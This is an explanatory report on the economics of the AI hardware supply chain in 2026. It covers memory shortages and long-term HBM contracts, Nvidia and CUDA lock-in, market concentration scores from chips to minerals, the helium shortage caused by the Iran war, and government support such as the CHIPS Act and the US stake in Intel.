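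Engineers reduce defects by tracing failures to their causes, and a foundry that makes more wafers sees more failures. Customers prefer the foundry with the better yield, which gives it more wafers to learn from. But the lead isn't permanent, because each new manufacturing process brings new problems for every foundry. Intel struggled for years with one such process, and TSMC overtook it around 2018. The leader in memory may also have changed. The OECD credited SK hynix with over half of the HBM market in 2025, but the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung passed it in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). In both cases, however, the company that caught up was already a very large chipmaker.

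Suppliers and customers also develop much of the technology together. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23 per cent of ASML and to put €1.38 billion into its research, years before EUV machines were ready for mass production. ASML in turn bought a maker of light sources and took a 24.9 per cent stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. Memory makers are moving the same way. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) mention custom versions of a coming HBM generation that the company is developing with particular customers. A newcomer would have to persuade such partners to spend scarce engineering time on a company that might fail.

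Patents probably matter less. Nikon's lithography patents were strong enough that ASML and Zeiss paid it €150 million in 2019 to settle their disputes, yet Nikon still could not make an EUV machine. A patent also has to describe the invention publicly and expires after about twenty years. Much of what a foundry knows about raising its yield never appears in a patent.

### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

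None of this fully explains Nvidia's position, since Nvidia owns no foundry and AMD can buy from the one Nvidia uses. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for GPUs used in AI, with gross margins above 70 per cent. It says AMD has struggled to catch up because of Nvidia's early start, chip performance and CUDA software.

Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, lets programmers use a GPU for general calculations instead of graphics. Nvidia has since added libraries of ready-made routines that it tunes to each new chip. Most AI researchers use a framework such as PyTorch instead of writing CUDA code themselves. The framework calls Nvidia's routines and can in principle call another company's. But a lab that switches to another company's chips must rewrite the routines it has optimised for speed, find out why a training run behaves slightly differently,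 and teach its engineers new tools. New methods also tend to appear first on the most widely used system, which gives researchers another reason to choose Nvidia.

This lock-in matters more for small buyers than for large ones. Suppose that moving to a rival chip costs $50 million in engineering and reduces the cost of compute by 20 per cent. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on compute should switch, because it would save $1 billion a year, but a university that spends $2 million would save only $400,000 a year and should stay. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, so a large customer can evidently do without CUDA for much of its work. Start-ups such as Modular are trying to make software that runs well on any chip, which would help smaller customers most.

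### Who gets the chips when there are not enough

Prices for AI hardware have risen a great deal, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, so suppliers still choose among buyers who are willing to pay. SK hynix said in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply.

One reason is that a missing part costs the buyer far more than the part itself. A company with only seven of the eight memory stacks for a $40,000 accelerator cannot sell it, so it cares more about guaranteed delivery than a slightly lower price. The supplier also wants a guarantee, because a memory factory takes years to build and memory makers have often finished one just as prices collapsed. They may prefer five years of guaranteed sales to this month's highest price.

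SK hynix and its customers make this exchange through contracts that usually last five years. 권 and 박 report that the contract price follows the market only within an agreed range. If the range is $8 to $12 for a given amount of memory, the customer pays $12 when the market price rises to $15 and $8 when it falls to $5. Unlike CME's futures, these contracts involve delivery of the memory itself.

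Customers also pay deposits, which give the supplier money for expansion and show which orders are real. During a shortage, buyers often order more than they need from several suppliers and cancel the surplus later. SK hynix says its deposits ensure that purchasing plans become actual orders. It also describes demand as twice its supply, though some of that demand may still be inflated by over-ordering.

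By October SK hynix had such agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. It said its output was effectively sold out until 2029, but that claim includes deals still under negotiation. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung was moving 60 to 70 per cent of its memory capacity into binding multi-year agreements. Micron has similar agreements, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said they would make the company's results more durable and predictable (Futurum Group, *Micron Q3 FY 2026*).

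Chip designers reserve packaging capacity in much the same way. An accelerator needs a packaging slot as well as a processor and memory, and Nvidia can book slots far ahead because TSMC can count on it to use them. A start-up's promise to use them would be less credible. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that large cloud companies can also book scarce processors far ahead. Long contracts can therefore keep rivals out even if nobody signed them for that purpose. A start-up that finished an excellent design late in 2026 would have found that SK hynix had already settled the volume and price of its 2027 HBM with its main customers.

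### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory used to be the part of the supply chain that most resembled a commodity. DRAM, the working memory in every phone, computer and server, follows common standards, and makers compete mainly on price, speed and capacity. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, describes how demand from AI data centres outran supply late that year. HBM made the shortage worse because it needs roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to hold the same amount of data. Each wafer that a manufacturer moves to HBM removes more memory from the phone market than it adds to the AI market.

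In IDC's forecast of December 2026, long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory that stores files (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). This figure measures capacity that buyers have secured, not memory already in use in AI data centres. Some of it may sit idle for a while, because cloud companies have sometimes obtained chips before they had the power to run them (TechSpot, 2026, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*).

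| IDC forecast, December 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | not given | about 180 million |
| Change in average phone price | not given | +28.7% | +16.5% |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Buyers of cheap phones lose the most. Phones under $200 were 42 per cent of all those shipped in 2025 and are forecast to be 19 per cent in 2027. Memory is a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and its maker has little profit to absorb an increase. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), written for IDC in August, reported that memory costs had risen more than 300 per cent in a year and forecast that sales in emerging markets would fall by over 20 per cent in 2026. Apple is expected to ship only 2.8 per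 cent fewer phones in 2027. It sells expensive phones and buys memory in enormous quantities, which gives it some of the advantages over small phone makers that cloud companies have over the phone industry.

The rise in the average price overstates the increase for any one model, because the average also goes up when cheap phones disappear, as 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) points out. Even so, IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 per cent. The direction of IDC's shipment forecasts seems much more reliable than the exact numbers. It has revised its forecast fall in phone shipments for 2026 from 13.9 per cent to 16.7 per cent and then to 14 per cent, and it cut its estimate for 2027 by 72 million phones between August and December.

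Memory makers have become extremely profitable. SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) in the third quarter, 80 per cent of its revenue (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Micron's operating margin rose from 26.8 to 81.2 per cent in a year. Its gross margin reached 84.9 per cent (Fortune, 2026), well above the 70 per cent that has made Nvidia the usual example of market power in AI. Most of this increase is economic rent, although memory makers also need profits from good years to cover losses in bad ones, such as the 7.7 trillion won SK hynix lost in 2023.

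High profits normally attract new supply, and IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028, and SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that SK hynix's managers argued that more investment and factories do not automatically increase supply. HBM needs more processing for each unit of memory, and finer circuits no longer increase output as much as they used to.

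The technical argument is sound, but the company also chooses how fast to expand. It plans to build the shells of new factories early and install equipment only as demand requires, to avoid a glut. This is reasonable after the losses of 2023, but it also means that the shortage depends partly on the decisions of three companies that profit from it, much as Mitchell said of the oil companies. This is not evidence that the three companies have agreed to hold back supply, and each would have good reasons to be cautious on its own.

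Accelerator makers are spreading their limited memory supply across more accelerators. Some of SK hynix's customers want stacks of eight memory chips instead of twelve. In stacks of twelve, 960 memory chips make 80 stacks, enough for ten accelerators with eight stacks each. In stacks of eight, the same chips supply fifteen accelerators, each with a third less memory unless the individual chips hold more. Customers would be unlikely to accept this if they could get enough memory by paying more.

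### Chips from Google, Amazon and other cloud companies

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI accelerators. These application-specific chips give up some of a GPU's flexibility to do a narrower range of calculations more cheaply. Google's are called TPUs, and Amazon's main line is Trainium. Nvidia's dominance is usually measured by its share of the GPU market, which understates the competition because it leaves out these chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, has estimated that Nvidia supplied over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2026, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.

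Nvidia's margin explains why cloud companies design their own chips. Suppose Nvidia sells an accelerator for $40,000 at a gross margin of 70 per cent, so that it costs $12,000 to make. A cloud company that could make an equally good chip for the same $12,000 would save $28,000 on each one, and would recover a design cost of $1 billion after about 36,000 chips. If its chip did only half as much work, the company would need two to replace each GPU, and would break even after replacing 62,500 GPUs. A hyperscaler buys far more than that, but a start-up may not sell that many in its lifetime. The OECD also notes that answering users' questions is less complex than training, so the growth of inference may favour specialised chips.

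A cloud company with its own chip can also bargain harder with Nvidia, even if it keeps buying GPUs. Its customers may benefit from the competition. But they can become dependent on that company, since the OECD found that these chips were typically available only through their designer's own cloud. A customer who adapts software to Nvidia's GPUs can run it at dozens of providers, whereas software tuned for Trainium generally has to run on Amazon's cloud.

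Much less changes further down the supply chain. TSMC makes the main Google and Amazon accelerators using ASML's machines, and these chips need HBM from the same three companies that supply Nvidia. When memory or packaging is the bottleneck, an extra TPU may mean one fewer GPU. Total computing capacity then grows only if the new chip gets more useful work out of each stack of memory or each packaging slot, which a specialised design sometimes does. Otherwise, Google's chips give Google a larger share of a fixed supply and some of the profit that would have gone to Nvidia.

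Custom chips could reduce dependence on TSMC if another foundry made them, which is why Samsung has pursued orders for them. A cloud company planning its next design has more freedom to choose a foundry than one that buys finished GPUs. But it would have to accept lower yields while the new foundry learned, and the foundry would still need EUV machines from ASML. Chinese companies have gone furthest towards a separate supply chain, largely because export controls left them little choice. Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of China's accelerator market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54 per cent, and the Chinese manufacturers that make its chips have to print them without EUV.

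## How concentrated the supply chain is and what a missing input does

Three companies sell high-bandwidth memory, but how much choice buyers have depends on the companies' sizes. Economists account for size with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

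In figures for 2025 from Akimitsu, the leading memory maker had about 57 per cent of the HBM market. Suppose that the other two had 23 and 20 per cent. The index would then be

57² + 23² + 20² = 3,249 + 529 + 400 = 4,178

which is very close to the published figure of 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 2.4. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which corresponds to about five and a half equal firms.

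The index does not measure spare capacity. When all three memory makers have already committed their output, a customer that loses one of them cannot turn to the other two, so even 2.4 overstates how many suppliers it can choose from.

### One scale from AI models to minerals

Researchers have mostly studied cloud services, chips and minerals separately and in different units. Akimitsu measures concentration in all three with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), using figures available in July 2026, and publishes the data and code. The sources range from official mineral statistics to market researchers' estimates. Akimitsu labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or proxy so that readers know how far to trust it.

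Many sources report small producers only as a group. Akimitsu includes the group in the market total but leaves its share out of the sum of squares, as if it consisted of countless tiny firms. The true concentration index can therefore only be higher than the calculated one.

| Market | Whose shares | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Companies | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
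| Cloud services | Companies | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Companies | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Companies | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Companies | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | Companies | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The paper's main finding is that markets become more concentrated as one moves from AI models towards the physical inputs. Most research and regulation on competition in AI concerns models and cloud services, which are the least concentrated markets in the table. The most concentrated markets are largely foreign- or state-controlled, and US antitrust agencies can do little about them. Akimitsu concludes that governments have to rely on export controls and industrial policy instead. Electricity has no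 concentration index because the obstacle there is the wait for a grid connection, not a dominant seller.

Some of these scores provide little information beyond the leading firm's market share. The 8,100 for packaging is TSMC's 90% share squared, with nothing added for its competitors. For a reader who already knows that share, the score is useful only for comparing packaging with a market such as HBM, where the second and third firms matter.

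### Who refines the minerals

For minerals, Akimitsu uses countries' shares instead of companies' and calculates a separate index for each stage. Reserves are the deposits that miners could profitably extract at current prices.

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
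| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

In every row, mining is more concentrated than reserves, and refining is more concentrated than mining. China has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines most of the cobalt mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. The refining scores for graphite, cobalt and rare earths again use only China's share, squared, so they are probably too low, and better data would strengthen the pattern.

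Akimitsu infers that most of this concentration comes from decisions about where to build plants, not from geology. Gallium is the clearest case, since refiners recover it as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2026), Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Akimitsu blames cheaper Chinese gallium for these closures, and cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current output. Companies have announced new projects in at least five countries.

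But rebuilding this capacity could take a long time. A new refinery needs assured ore supplies and customers, and Chinese refiners with two decades of investment behind them can cut their prices until it fails. A new mine usually takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production. Changing materials can even increase dependence on China. Manufacturers can replace mined graphite with synthetic graphite, for example, but China makes 91 to 94 per cent of the synthetic graphite suitable for batteries. Cobalt is easier to avoid. Cobalt-free batteries took more than 55 per cent of the electric-car market in 2025, up from about 10 per cent in 2020.

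Some of these minerals are also less closely tied to AI than the paper's single chain suggests. Data centres use cobalt and graphite mostly in batteries, and a data centre that already has its batteries can run for years without more of either. AI processors are made mainly of silicon, and data centres need gallium chiefly for optical links and power electronics.

### Why a cheap input can still stop production

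A high HHI shows that a buyer has few alternatives, but not how much a price rise would hurt. That depends on how much of the product's cost the input accounts for. Suppose that making one chip takes quantities x₁, x₂ and so on of various inputs, at prices p₁, p₂ and so on. The cost of the chip is

C = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

and input i's share of that cost is θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ / C.

If pᵢ rises slightly, the manufacturer pays a little more for each of the xᵢ units it already uses, so ∂C/∂pᵢ = xᵢ. The manufacturer could also change its mix of inputs. But if it was already using the cheapest mix, a small adjustment saves it almost nothing. Multiplying both sides by pᵢ/C turns the result into percentages:

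(∂C/∂pᵢ) · (pᵢ/C) = pᵢxᵢ/C = θᵢ

The left side is the elasticity of cost to the input's price, the percentage by which cost rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. It equals the input's share of cost.

A large price rise increases a manufacturer's costs most when it cannot use any less of the input. If the price becomes k times what it was, cost then rises by a fraction θᵢ(k − 1). Akimitsu calls gallium's share of a chip's cost negligible without giving a number, so this example uses a hypothetical input with a share of 0.01 per cent. A tenfold price rise adds 0.0001 × 9, or 0.09 per cent, to the chip's cost. For an accelerator that costs $12,000 to make, the input's cost rises from $1.20 to $12. But if the manufacturer cannot get the input at all, it cannot finish the accelerator and loses the whole sale.

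Akimitsu concludes that the danger lies in losing the input and not in paying more for it. This is right for a complete cut-off, but most shortages are partial, and then the price helps to decide who gets what is left. A chipmaker that spends $1.20 on an input can outbid almost any buyer for whom the same input is a major expense. If chipmakers normally use a share u of the world's supply and a share L disappears, they can in principle still buy everything they need as long as

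u ≤ 1 − L

If 30 per cent of supply disappears, the rest can cover chipmakers' needs as long as they normally use no more than 70 per cent of the total. If 99 per cent disappears, that limit falls to 1 per cent. Even after the smaller loss, chipmakers have to get the remaining supply delivered before their stocks run out.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The war with Iran tested this reasoning. Chipmakers blow helium over the back of a silicon wafer during etching to carry heat away, and current processes have no workable replacement (Chan 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin 2026) puts world production in 2025 at 190 million cubic metres, with 81 million from the United States, 63 million from Qatar and 18 million from Russia. By Akimitsu's conventions, this gives an HHI of about 3,055, equivalent to 3.3 countries with equal shares. Helium is therefore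 less concentrated than HBM and far less concentrated than gallium.

That score understates the danger to the largest chipmakers, because they did not buy helium from each country in proportion to its output. According to *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026), Taiwan got about 69 per cent of its helium from Qatar and South Korea about 65 per cent. The same index for Taiwan's suppliers would therefore be at least 4,761 (69²). *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, a category that includes helium, rose from 46 to nearly 88 per cent in four years.

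Qatar halted production on 2 March 2026, days after the war began. Later that month, Iranian strikes caused damage that Qatar's state gas company said would take years to repair and would reduce annual helium exports by 14 per cent. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked the remaining exports. About 200 special liquid-helium containers, each worth around $1 million, were stuck in the region. They keep helium liquid for only 35 to 48 days before it warms and starts to escape, so exporters could not simply wait for the strait to reopen.

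Other producers could do little to increase supply. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and companies need special equipment to capture it, which Australia lacks despite its large gas exports. The spot price doubled within three weeks, but spot sales normally make up only about 2 per cent of the market. The effect on contracts came later. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, would raise its helium prices by more than 30 per cent on average from July.

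China then temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). China produced only about 3 million cubic metres in 2025, so the ban probably mattered more as a sign that governments had begun to hoard than for the supply it removed. A few days later, Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found that American suppliers had replaced Qatar as the leading source for all three.

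In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) still put the loss at about 30 per cent of world supply. Yet a chemist it interviewed had not heard of any company closing a plant. Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Early in the war, SK hynix had said there was almost no chance the shortage would affect it, and TSMC had expected no significant impact. This evidence is weak because chipmakers have good reason to reassure customers and a small loss of output could easily go unreported. But a long stoppage at a major Asian plant would have been hard to hide while the whole industry was short of chips.

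Akimitsu's argument about price holds up well. At the American base price of about $12 per cubic metre, the world's helium output in 2025 would have cost some $2.3 billion before transport. SK hynix's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 27 times that, so it could easily afford a 30 per cent price increase.

Chip production apparently continued even though a large part of the helium supply disappeared. South Korea's memory makers probably had several months of stock, and Asian buyers found other sources. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that in a shortage suppliers allocate helium by importance, so chip factories and hospitals are served first. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together use 17 per cent of helium, the same share as balloons and other lifting uses. Chipmakers may use a larger share worldwide, but almost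 certainly much less than the 70 per cent that remained, so other users probably bore most of the loss.

If chipmakers had been last in line for helium, switching to another gas would not have solved the problem. A physicist told Marketplace that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much. If helium were 0.01 per cent of a chip's cost, switching to an equal amount of neon would double the cost of the chip. The world also produces far too little neon. Goodin puts output at about 800 million litres a year, which is less than half a per cent of helium output.

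Gallium would be a harder test because China makes 99 per cent of it. If China stopped selling, other buyers would have very little to resell at any price. China has restricted gallium exports since 2023, and a government that restricts exports can choose whom to refuse, whereas Qatar wanted to sell its helium and could not. How long chipmakers could hold out would depend on stocks, which governments do not always keep. The United States sold its federal helium reserve in 2024, two years before the war.

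### Countries, companies and the missing score for Nvidia

The most serious weakness in Akimitsu's comparison is that it measures concentration by company for models and chips but by country for minerals. In the usage data behind the score of 1,150 for AI models, Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of activity and American developers about 33 per cent. Scoring models by country would give 66² + 33² = 5,445, nearly five times as much. If ten equal Chinese companies made all of China's gallium, the score for gallium by company would be about 980, lower than for AI models.

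Akimitsu recognises that models look competitive by company and concentrated by country, but still ranks both kinds of score on one scale. Whether the company or country score is more useful depends on the threat. Ten gallium companies may compete on price, but one government can stop all of them from exporting. The rise in concentration from cloud services to EUV machines is the more convincing part of the finding, because all of those scores are for companies.

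The figure for model usage also comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably spread their requests more evenly than other users. The true concentration score could therefore be a good deal higher than this figure, which Akimitsu labels a proxy. The cloud figure is also a proxy, because it measures revenue from all cloud services, not AI capacity.

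The paper gives no score for AI accelerators, only the leading company's 86 per cent share. This is inconsistent, since the packaging score relies on the leader's share alone. The same method would give accelerators a score of at least 7,396 (86²), higher than any company-level score except those for packaging and EUV machines. Nvidia is American, so US antitrust law applies to it, whether or not it has done anything unlawful. Accelerators are therefore an important exception to the claim that antitrust law does not apply to the most concentrated markets.

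How concentrated the accelerator market is depends on which chips one counts. The paper attributes the 86 per cent figure to a 2021 study in one place and to analysts' estimates in another. If Google's and Amazon's chips count as competitors, Epoch AI's estimate of over 60 per cent for Nvidia implies a concentration score of at least 3,600. That minimum is less than half the score implied by an 86 per cent share, but still twice the agencies' threshold.

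### ChatGPT's supply chain from the mine to the scrapyard

In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) follow one product, ChatGPT, through its supply chain instead of comparing many markets. They divide the chain into infrastructure, preparation, deployment and e-waste. Infrastructure includes minerals, chips and data centres, while preparation includes collecting data, training the model and paying people to label examples. They rely on company documents, journalism and earlier research.

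Data labelling shows how a low concentration score could mislead. OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling harmful material so that OpenAI could make its models less toxic. Companies can buy such work in many countries, through outsourcing firms or online platforms, so the concentration score (HHI) for data labelling would probably be low. This makes OpenAI's supply secure, but it also means that workers can easily lose the work when a client takes it elsewhere. Data workers have formed the African Content Moderators Union and gone to court, but many have short contracts, which make bargaining hard.

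Calculating an index also requires knowing who the sellers are. Nvidia reported obtaining tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies, and many firms further along the chain keep their suppliers secret. OpenAI did not at first say where it had trained its model, and a Microsoft executive later revealed that it was in Iowa. Muldoon and colleagues want stricter disclosure laws. They point out that Germany's supply chain law covers only companies with at least 1,000 employees, while AI developers tend to employ few people and outsource a lot of work.

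The same secrecy weakens their own study. Its pages on e-waste cover discarded data-centre equipment in general, because the public record does not show where ChatGPT's old servers went. Many of its figures date from 2023 and 2024. They chose ChatGPT partly because so much information about it is public, and they acknowledge that a Chinese company's supply chain would look very different.

The study also covers people outside the market, such as activists in Chile who have opposed a Google data centre in Santiago and lithium extraction in the Atacama Desert, largely because of the water both would use. Muldoon and colleagues hope such groups will join forces with workers along the supply chain. They see bottlenecks as an opportunity because workers at a company that everyone depends on could threaten to stop work, much as Mitchell's coal miners did.

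Their evidence for this is modest. In the most effective action they describe, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened in 2023 to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. These employees were highly paid and hard to replace, and they were not acting on behalf of anyone in Kenya or Chile. Muldoon and colleagues concede that few coalitions across the chain exist so far, and that most consist of one group expressing support for another.

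*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the study connects the stages of the chain but not the problems, which often compete. For example, a new mineral refinery outside China would lower the HHI and make a cut-off less dangerous, but it could bring pollution and heavy water use to people who had neither. Akimitsu mentions local opposition to mining, but only as a reason new supply takes years to arrive, and the study's indices don't measure what those communities could lose.

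## How governments finance and steer chip production

Public support helped build some of the dominant firms in today's supply chain. When TSMC began in 1987, the Taiwanese government provided 48 per cent of its capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28 per cent. Its first factory and many of its engineers came from a state laboratory, which had licensed chip technology from the American company RCA in 1976.

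American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV lithography. In 1997 a consortium led by Intel began paying three of them about $250 million to develop it further. The US government let ASML join but was unwilling to share the technology with Japanese companies, which helps explain why Nikon never sold an EUV machine. Britain had less success with Inmos, a state chipmaker it founded in 1978 and sold six years later.

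### What each kind of support buys

Governments now use six main instruments, which differ in who loses if a plant fails. If a company gets a $2 billion grant towards a $20 billion plant, taxpayers bear a tenth of the cost whether or not the plant finds customers. Officials can limit the risk by paying in stages and reclaiming money if the company breaks its promises. In return for the grant, the government gets a say in what the company builds and where.

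A tax credit at the present US rate of 35 per cent would give the same company up to $7 billion. Officials do not choose which companies receive the credit, which leaves less room for favouritism but also means they cannot turn down a weak project. The company normally gets the credit only once the plant is in service, so it bears the risk of delay. Taxpayers bear the risk that companies claim far more than expected.

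A government that lends to a chip plant earns interest and, if the plant does well, gets its money back. If the plant fails, the government can lose most of what it lent, and it gets no share of the profits if the plant is very successful.

A tariff puts the cost on people who buy imports. If a chip costs $120 to make at home and $100 abroad, a 25 per cent tariff raises the price of the import to $125 and makes the domestic plant competitive. Buyers then pay at least $20 more per chip, and the government collects duty on whatever they still import. A plant takes years to build, and its owner bears the risk that a later government will drop the tariff.

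Purchase commitments protect a producer against a lack of customers or a collapse in prices. They suit minerals well because Chinese refiners may undercut a new rival. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product. If the market price is $60, the department pays the remaining $50. In return, it gets a more secure supply and a share of the gain if prices rise.

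A government that buys a stake in a chipmaker shares its profits and losses. It also gains an interest in that company's success while still setting tariffs and awarding grants that affect the company's rivals.

### CHIPS Act awards and TSMC in Arizona

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for American chip plants and created a tax credit, initially set at 25 per cent. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards of more than $33 billion, about three-quarters of it for four companies.

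| Company | Maximum grant in the final award | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Processor plants and packaging in four states |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | Processor plants in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | Memory plants in Idaho and New York |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Processor plants in Texas |
| SK hynix | $0.5 billion | HBM packaging in Indiana |

The department pays as companies reach milestones. TSMC had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, and its award also included up to $5 billion in loans. The Trump administration then reopened some awards and began to ask for shares. It turned the unpaid part of Intel's grant into stock. In December 2025, it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for EUV machines.

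In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit to 35 per cent but still required construction to begin by the end of 2026. The credit is probably worth far more to TSMC than the grant. *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026) puts the company's planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion, and the grant equals 2.5 per cent of that. If only $100 billion of the investment qualified, the credit would be $35 billion.

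TSMC originally planned, in 2020, to spend $12 billion in Arizona. It added the latest $100 billion in July 2026 (Deng, 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*). The first plant uses a 4-nanometre process from the same family as the one used to make Nvidia's B200. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, found that the plant was increasing production and contributing to profits. TSMC expects to move equipment into a third plant in September 2027 and has begun preparing the site of a fourth.

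TSMC has finished the building for the second plant, is installing machines and has brought volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. TSMC is also assessing sites in Texas.

TSMC said in early 2025 that yields in Arizona were comparable to those in Taiwan. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 per cent more. If the processors make up a tenth of an accelerator's price, a 20 per cent premium on them adds only 2 per cent to that price.

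Most of TSMC's production will stay in Taiwan. 张 reports that TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging there over the next few years, and five or six abroad. In 2025 TSMC expected Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once it had completed the plants then planned. If TSMC were the only maker of such chips and the rest of its capacity were in Taiwan, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration by country would fall from 10,000 to 5,800 (70² + 30²), but the HHI by company would stay at 10,000. The Arizona plants can therefore protect customers against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but not against TSMC's market power.

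### The US government as Intel's shareholder

In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would invest $8.9 billion in 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake. The money was $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme under which Intel makes chips for the Defense Department. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid Intel and to share in the resulting profits.

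Trump posted that the United States had paid nothing for its Intel shares, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). If Intel would have received all the CHIPS grants anyway, its shareholders gave up almost a tenth of the company for no new money. But the grants depended on milestones that Intel might have missed, so getting the cash at once was worth something. Intel's lawyers cite the immediate release of the money as a concession that the board won.

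Court documents described by Stan suggest that Intel's board had little room to refuse. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that rejection would have unpredictable consequences. He also told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Earlier that month, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. An Intel shareholder is suing the board and the department. Intel wants the case dismissed, and a judge is due to hear it on 10 December 2026.

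The government's stake in Intel has done well as an investment. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values it at about $61 billion at Intel's record close in June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November, still 2.75 times what the government paid. Trump said in July that the country had made "60 or $70 billion", but even at the record close the gain was only about $52 billion.

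But the policy was meant to get an American company to make advanced chips for others, so the share price is a poor measure of whether the policy is working. Intel's foundry business had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58 per cent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). That figure includes work for other parts of Intel, so it isn't a measure of sales to outside customers.

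The deal also keeps Intel committed to manufacturing by making it expensive to leave the foundry business. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51 per cent, the government may buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. At November's price of $56.28, this right would be worth about $8 billion to the government, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. However, it might also prevent a sale to an owner who would run the foundry better.

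### A chip tariff with large exemptions

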